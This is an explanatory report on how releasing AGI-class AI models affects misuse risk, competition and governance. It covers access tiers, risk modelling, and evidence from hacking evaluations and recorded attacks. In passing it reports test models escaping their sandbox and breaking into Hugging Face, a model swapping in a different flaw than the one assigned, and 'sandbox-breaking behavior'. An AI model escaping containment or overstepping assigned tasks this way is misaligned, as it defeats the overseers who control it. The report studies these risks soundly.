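# Releasing AGI-class AI models to the public: effects on misuse, competition and governance

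## What AGI-class models are and what releasing them means

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract or answering questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term this way. An AGI-class model is a general-purpose model that can do much of the work of a skilled professional with little human direction. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Specialists disagree on whether any existing model qualifies as AGI.

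By the autumn of 2026 several companies had AGI-class models. They sold some to anyone with a subscription and limited others to organisations they had vetted, while a few developers published theirs for download. All three are ways of releasing a model, but they differ a good deal in who can use it, who can see what users do with it, and who can withdraw it.

### Weights, hosting and downloads

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights contain nearly all of the model's capabilities. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further on new material.

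With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. People type into an app, or software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers come back. With open weights, the developer puts the files on a public site, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Most open-weight releases are not open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that explained how its training data was put together, which the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

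Not everyone who may download a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even compressed to half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes. That is essentially out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Someone without a server room would have to rent access to a copy hosted by the developer or another firm.

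### Four steps of access

| Step | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer | The developer |
| Restricted release | Vetted organisations or individuals | The developer, and any cloud partner that hosts the model | The developer, for one user or for all |
| Hosted access for everyone | Anyone with an account, often a paid one | The developer, and any cloud partner that hosts the model | The developer, for one user or for all |
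| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with a host willing to rent it out | Only whoever runs a given copy | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy alone |

Developers deploy a model internally before releasing it, and can keep it internal for as long as they like. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one the public can use. To control internal use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model's weights, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Keeping a model internal does not fully protect people outside the company, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of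 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

In a restricted release, the developer gives hosted access to outsiders it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. When hosted access is open to everyone, the developer no longer vets users but still runs the model, so it can quickly tighten a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. Governments can also act through the developer, as when US export controls temporarily cut customers off from an earlier Mythos model.

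*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, places the critical boundary at the point where a model's weights become public. Before then, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, watch for suspicious patterns or shut the system down. Afterwards, users can copy, retrain and share the model out of the developer's sight, and no one can recall the copies. Zhang grants that a simple split between open and closed is too crude, since documentation, licences and built-in protections vary within both groups. But publishing the weights is still a yes-or-no choice, and the only one of these choices that a company cannot later reverse.

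A developer can release the same model at two levels of access, so that the public can use it without getting all of its abilities. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is sold publicly and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted users can use those abilities through Mythos.

### The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

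OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this model marked the arrival of AGI, Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model."

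In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The published results do not show that Astra meets this definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement gave no score for Astra on GDPval, a test built from economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Anthropic, a competitor, lists Astra at 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, and freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, but a success rate of about one in five is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most work.

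The evidence in Astra's favor came mainly from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 game-like puzzles with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. When the test appeared in the spring, the best models scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the launch-day analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort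 set to none.

People can reasonably disagree about which score is fairer. The higher score is legitimate because human players also remember their reasoning between moves. But it measures the model together with its supporting software, and the widely shared comparison with OpenAI's previous model, which scored 7.8%, used a different harness for each model.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester. The foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which differs from OpenAI's definition. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of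 the industry's claims, also found the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, and wanted to know how robust it would be on open-ended tasks.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes other definitions of AGI, including one from 1997 based on usefulness in industrial and military operations and one from Google DeepMind in 2023 that divides AGI into five levels. According to The Decoder, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once added a financial test of about $100 billion in returns for early investors. With so many definitions, people who agree on everything Astra does can still disagree on whether it is AGI. There is also money at stake in the label. *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, an article in The Next Web, discusses Brockman's phrase alongside OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and planned stock market listing.

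OpenAI slowed the launch because of Astra's hacking skills, not because of the label. It judged that those skills might reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

### The properties that matter for release

Breadth of skill is one reason release is difficult. Zhang observes that the knowledge of biology, chemistry and code that makes a model worth paying for overlaps heavily with the knowledge that makes it dangerous. Because a company cannot release just the useful part of a model's weights, it can only try to suppress particular uses, as Anthropic does in Fable. Models' skills are also uneven. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they failed at simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and the pattern continues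 in newer models. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 41.3% on the freelance projects. A model can therefore fall well short of AGI on any definition and still be expert in the one field that worries a security agency.

The length of task a model can finish alone determines how much expertise the user has to supply. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is also based on how much a model can do alone. OpenAI found that Astra, with the right tools, can discover unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

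Anyone with hosted access to a model can cheaply multiply the work it does by running many copies at once, which a company cannot do with a skilled employee. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday work, costs developers $7.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution*. If a hundred copies each wrote a million tokens, very roughly 750,000 words, the output would cost $750, plus a smaller charge for what they read. Google markets this way of working as a feature. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) describes a system in which a stronger model plans a project and several Hydrogen agents work on different parts of it at the same time. A host can cap how many copies one customer runs, but with open weights the number is limited only by the user's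 hardware.

### How release became a decision

AI researchers had generally published their models for years. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that was startling at the time but is weak by today's standards. It published only a small version, with 124 million weights, because of the risk it saw that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics thought the caution was excessive, but it set a lasting precedent for developers to hold a model back, watch what happened and then reconsider.

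When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered only hosted access. In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane named and justified this approach, in which people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and prevents them from reverse-engineering it. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) against treating models as simply open or closed, and described six levels of access from fully closed to fully open.

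Companies then began to tie the decision to test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies committed to frontier safety policies, in which a developer promises specific precautions if a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Several of them also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

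In 2026 the thresholds began to affect releases. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before its paying subscribers. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defence companies in late October and made it widely available on 10 November. These companies gave a single model to more users in stages, ending with hosted access, whereas OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 consisted of larger and larger models and ended with a public download.

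### Who could use what in early December 2026

Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. OpenAI's best public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both OpenAI models are available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers through the API, where Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

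A model released to the public tends to be available mainly to people who pay. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a $100-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, though Google was also giving 10,000 scientists six months of free use. People on the free Gemini app could use the lesser Hydrogen model when Google's software judged it suitable for their request.

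Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service from 23 October and published the weights about two weeks later. The company had left cybersecurity data out of the model's training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, but firms that sell it as a service and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open and closed models on one fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on 3 December Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

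American companies were adding more open models. Amazon had just released its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Nvidia had announced a family called Nemotron 4, and its first model was due in early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

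## How wider access changes the risk of misuse

The same model can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a given period, and points out that this can change with the conditions of deployment even if the model does not. For misuse, one can estimate it by multiplying six factors:

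**Expected harm per year = number of users × share who intend serious harm × share of those who have the other means they need × uplift × share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop × harm per success**

Uplift here is how much the model adds to a person's chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation for cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Splitting the number of attackers into users, intent and means makes it easier to see what a release changes.

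Public release mainly increases the number of users. It also removes the vetting that kept out people with harmful intent. The share of users who have the other resources needed for an attack probably falls, because vetted users tend to work in well-equipped organisations and most of the public do not. Release does not change how much the model can help a particular person, or how much damage a successful attack does. The effect on safeguards depends on the kind of release. Anthropic's public Fable model has tighter safeguards than the restricted Mythos, but people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

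### A worked example

Suppose a developer can either give a model to 1,000 vetted users or sell hosted access to 100 million people. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each person with the intent and the means to misuse the model makes one attempt a year.

| Factor | 1,000 vetted users | 100 million public users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who intend serious harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
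| Share of those with the other means | 50% | 5% |
| Uplift (added chance of success) | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Share of attempts safeguards fail to stop | 100% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$500** | **$10 million** |

Public users outnumber vetted users 100,000 to one, but the expected harm from public users is only 20,000 times as high. Vetting makes bad intent ten times rarer, which raises the harm ratio, but vetted users also have better equipment and unfiltered access, which lower it.

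Expected harm is proportional to each factor, so the assumptions that matter most are those with the widest range of plausible values. If the public safeguards failed every time, expected harm would rise fivefold, to $50 million. If one person in 10,000 intended serious harm, it would rise a hundredfold, to $1 billion, and surveys can't reliably measure how many people have such intentions. Harm per success varies even more, since a pandemic could cost millions of times as much as a ransomware attack on a small firm. Changes in the safeguards' failure rate could lower the total by a larger factor than they could raise it, since cutting the rate from 20% to 0.1% would reduce the public figure to $50,000.

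If a spy or thief controls one of the 1,000 vetted accounts and the other assumptions stay the same, expected harm rises from $500 to $5 million, half the figure for a public release. Most of the safety of a restricted release therefore depends on vetting and account security.

### Marginal risk

The calculation so far compares the new model with no AI at all, but attackers may already have something nearly as good. Suppose an older open-weight model raises their chance of success by 4 percentage points. Attackers stopped by the new model's safeguards can still use the old model, and those who get past the safeguards gain only 6 more points. The public release then adds $6 million a year to expected harm instead of $10 million. If the old model added 9 points, the release would add only $1 million a year.

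The marginal risk of open weights is the risk they add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework most often used to assess it. In six steps, the analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

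Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. It needs redoing for models with hacking skills like GPT-6 Astra's. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

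Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which alternatives a model is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, models from an earlier year and the company's own previous model. Alaga and Chen (2025) found in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A company that switches from the first baseline to the second can report a much lower marginal risk for the same model.

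Even with a clear baseline, many small increases can add up. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can substantially raise total risk even if the marginal risk of each one appears acceptable. In the example above, suppose ten successive releases each add one percentage point of uplift. Each adds only $1 million a year compared with the one before, but together they add the full $10 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to judging each open-weight release against the previous one.

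David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute in Montreal, rejects the concept of marginal risk more bluntly in *Marginal Risk is BS*. He argues that a laboratory that risks starting a pandemic through poor security is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. He also notes that a developer can make each marginal increase look smaller by taking smaller steps, and that ten developers who each add 1% to the risk in a month together add about 10%, a rate that would roughly triple the total in a year. Krueger concedes that simple addition can overstate the danger, because AI projects use similar technology and their risks are not independent.

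These objections show that marginal risk cannot establish whether the total is acceptable. It is still the right measure of how much harm a company would prevent by withholding one particular model, which may be very little if an equally useful model is already free to download. Measuring the total requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both approaches, and a developer could publish both figures. These should be absolute amounts rather than percentages because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

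### Whom public access helps most

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, which a single uplift figure does not show. Zhang describes a five-tier scale from the research organisation RAND, ranging from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Company policies are less precise, so two companies can both test for uplift and mean very different things by it. Of the twelve policies that Zhang surveyed in April 2026, one specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, several used labels such as "low-skilled", and Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's described no attacker.

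Novices have the most to gain from wider access because they start with the least skill and money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is particularly worried about this group in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Few people have had both the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale, but Amodei argues that AI could raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a virologist with a PhD (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*). Skill and motive do sometimes occur together, and Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

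A skilled criminal group already has the motive and much of the knowledge it needs. AI mainly gives it more labour, which lets it attack more victims or spend less on each. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of successful attacks considerably for small businesses but only modestly for large ones. Public access matters to such groups because they would be unlikely to pass vetting, although they could try to buy or steal a vetted user's account.

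A state with strong intelligence services depends least on public release, because it can employ experts, build its own models or try to steal the weights of someone else's. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, though they knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Weaker states depend more on public release. Zhang recounts that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released to the public, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

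The available modelling supports this ranking only at the extremes. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Their estimate of damage fell for espionage by the most capable states, partly because of how they produced the numbers. They found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the change in damage for the scenarios in between. Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one scenario, and a language model simulating experts supplied the figures for the rest. On the one scenario that both assessed, the humans expected much larger increases than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

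### Why an AGI-class model is different

Someone who uses a search engine or a simple chatbot to find and explain information still has to judge whether it is right, carry out the work and fix what goes wrong. That helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues doubted in 2024 that access to information was the main barrier to a biological attack. An AGI-class model can do much of the computer work itself, including the troubleshooting, and one person can run many copies. One determined person may then be able to carry out a plan that once needed a team, so a shortage of skilled accomplices offers less protection.

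Wider access can greatly increase the risk of misuse because an attack takes several steps. Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, given success in the one before. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, a novice with a 50% chance at each step has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. If a model raises the chance at every step to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 11%, more than a hundred times higher. If the model instead made one step certain and left the other nine at 50%, the overall chance would only double, to about 0.2%. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that autonomy also multiplies the consequences of any single misuse, and they would restrict access to highly autonomous systems, even those with otherwise modest capabilities.

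People who want to misuse a model still need other resources. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and physical work that the model cannot do, while a cyberattack may require little more than a computer and an internet connection. A much larger share of people therefore have the other resources needed for a cyberattack. The price of computing also limits misuse. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, a billion output tokens cost $40,000, more than the total budget of a novice as Clymer and colleagues define one. Cheaper models and stolen accounts weaken this limit.

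The risk of being caught deters some would-be attackers, and a hosted service can increase that risk by keeping records, banning accounts and reporting users to the police. The risk also limits how often attackers act. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver of change, and the simulated experts' reasons for this included attackers' fear of detection and lack of infrastructure.

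### Where the product model breaks down

In practice the six factors affect one another, so multiplying them works only if the analyst adjusts each one for the others. A more capable model raises the chance of success, which may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. It also supplies some of the means that people lack, so a larger share of them can attempt an attack. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after deployment as the pool of adversaries grows. With 100 million users, more people are looking for a jailbreak, and anyone who finds one can share it. The 20% failure rate in the example could then rise to nearly 100% for everyone at once, until the developer fixes the flaw.

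Wider access also reaches defenders. If they use the model to repair software or detect attacks, the harm from each successful misuse may fall. The product leaves out the other benefits of release. So does Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which they say is not a complete basis for release decisions.

The average can also be misleading, because very rare attacks may account for most of the expected harm. In the example, each success does $100 million of damage. The average would be nearly the same if 999 successes in 1,000 did $1 million of damage each and the other one did $100 billion, but about 99% of the expected harm would then come from that single attack. At the example's rate of one success every ten years, a $100 billion attack would happen about once in 10,000 years on average, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of how likely it was.

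Experts' estimates have the same lopsided shape. When Murray and colleagues gave experts a ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates of total risk pulled the average above the range containing the middle half of the estimates. The tail of high estimates grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. Developers of AGI-class models therefore need to estimate the worst plausible outcomes separately, because a small error in their probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

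## Evidence on misuse in cyberattacks and biology

Researchers can estimate uplift by giving a model a task and seeing how far it gets alone, or by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Neither method counts attacks, which requires records of what criminals and spies have done with AI. The results can seem to conflict, partly because they concern different models. Testers can often assess a new model before release, while a trial with people takes months, and in 2026 researchers were still publishing trials of models from 2025.

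### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that it built from about 20 machines in four subnetworks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

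Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version it received later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder pointed out that anyone could already use that model through ChatGPT or the API.

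Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $800 and $4,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. More spending would probably have raised the scores. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models, performance rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no plateau.

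The simulation's biggest omission is active defenders. The network has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Defenders could make a large difference to an attack this long. If they had a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, an attacker who could otherwise complete all 32 steps would succeed only about 19% of the time.

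The consulting firm Booz Allen tried to fill part of this gap by testing models on a defended network and scoring them on what its traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors showed. Only Claude Mythos reached full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The firm had given the models no supporting software, and the headline indicates that adding a cheap piece of it was enough to change the ranking. A low score for a model tested without such software is therefore weak evidence that attackers could not use it.

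*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures a narrower skill in more detail, using 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and related browsers. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The task is realistic because attackers can study a patch while many computers still lack it. The benchmark awards credit for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target. Software checks each one, in many cases against random values, so a model cannot pass by claiming success.

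Lee and Brumley found that the eight public models they tested could usually reach the faulty code but rarely got much further than causing a crash. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that this gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been hard to see because both scored near the maximum on older tests. Their similar scores on The Last Ones therefore did not mean that they were equally dangerous.

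| Model | Access when tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, no complete attack |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Restricted | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 attacks complete |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Restricted | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attacks complete |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attacks complete |
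| GPT-5.5 | Public | ExploitBench | Ran its own code through 1 of 41 flaws, and only with OpenAI's own tool |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | ExploitBench | Ran its own code through 18 of 41 flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before public release | ExploitBench | Full marks on all 41 flaws, taking the best of five attempts |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score may partly reflect its memory of published flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed on one task to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. To reduce the advantage of memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian technology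 firm noze, puts Astra's score on the newer flaws at 39%. The fall from 100% may exaggerate the effect of memory, because the two scores may be based on different definitions of success.

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical largely because of its performance outside benchmarks. Experts set it to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it for safety without giving it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its published benchmark results reflect the access given to approved defenders, so they do not show what an ordinary subscriber could get the model to do.

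An outside assessment by the security company Irregular was somewhat less alarming. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved none of the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In separate tasks on evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%. The model's ability to find and exploit flaws had therefore risen sharply, but its ability to avoid detection, which The Last Ones does not test, had hardly changed.

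OpenAI and Irregular appear to disagree about hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 assisting agents and many hours on each of a few targets, whereas Irregular ran a large set of challenges. Each result could be right for its own conditions. For a public release, OpenAI's result better indicates what a patient, well-funded user might achieve if safeguards failed, while Irregular's better indicates how often a typical attempt would work.

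Later models have continued the trend. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The test measures the ability to find flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers. Anthropic also wrote that any hacking skill in Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model with no specific training for hacking, probably came from its general improvement. If so, developers cannot keep models from gaining this skill just by leaving hacking out of their training goals.

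In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizon for hacking, the length of task they can complete with 80% success, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Time horizons usually use a 50% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to support a precise growth rate, but the test is now too easy to show where the best models fail.

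### A trial with human attackers

A model that can hack alone does not necessarily turn a novice into a hacker, because the novice still has to choose a target, set up the tools and notice when the model is wrong. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this in a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and set everyone three simulated attacks (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026).

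Most of the differences were too small to separate from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The novices' gains came mainly in the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped them finish. The AI refused requests from half of the participants who used it, and 40% of that group had to ask at least three more times, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and some of their safeguards.

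The participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, before AISI's first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026. The trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable beginners to carry out complex attacks, but it provides little evidence about a model that can perform the whole attack itself. Repeating the trial with GPT-6 Astra would mostly test whether novices can get past the model's safeguards and give it a sensible goal.

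### Recorded cyberattacks

Developers of hosted models can see some misuse directly. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a publicly available programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in to make a few decisions. Claude also sometimes invented login details or claimed that public information was secret, which slowed the attackers down.

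OpenAI's October 2025 threat report was less alarming. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, and it found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. Google reported the following month that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that queried an open-weight Chinese model. In a May 2025 intelligence forecast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient by 2027, but the forecast did not include a count of attacks.

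These accounts show that attackers use publicly available models, and Bengio and colleagues reached the same conclusion from companies' security analyses. The accounts are much less useful for estimating how much harm the models add. The number of banned networks depends on how hard the company looks for them, and Anthropic can describe how much of an operation Claude performed but may not know whether the group would have succeeded by other means. All four publications also predate Mythos Preview, so they cannot show what attackers do with models that capable.

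The PHP case of October 2026 involved newer models. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and the project issued emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. Word of the flaws had leaked early. Because many sites had not yet installed the fixes, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

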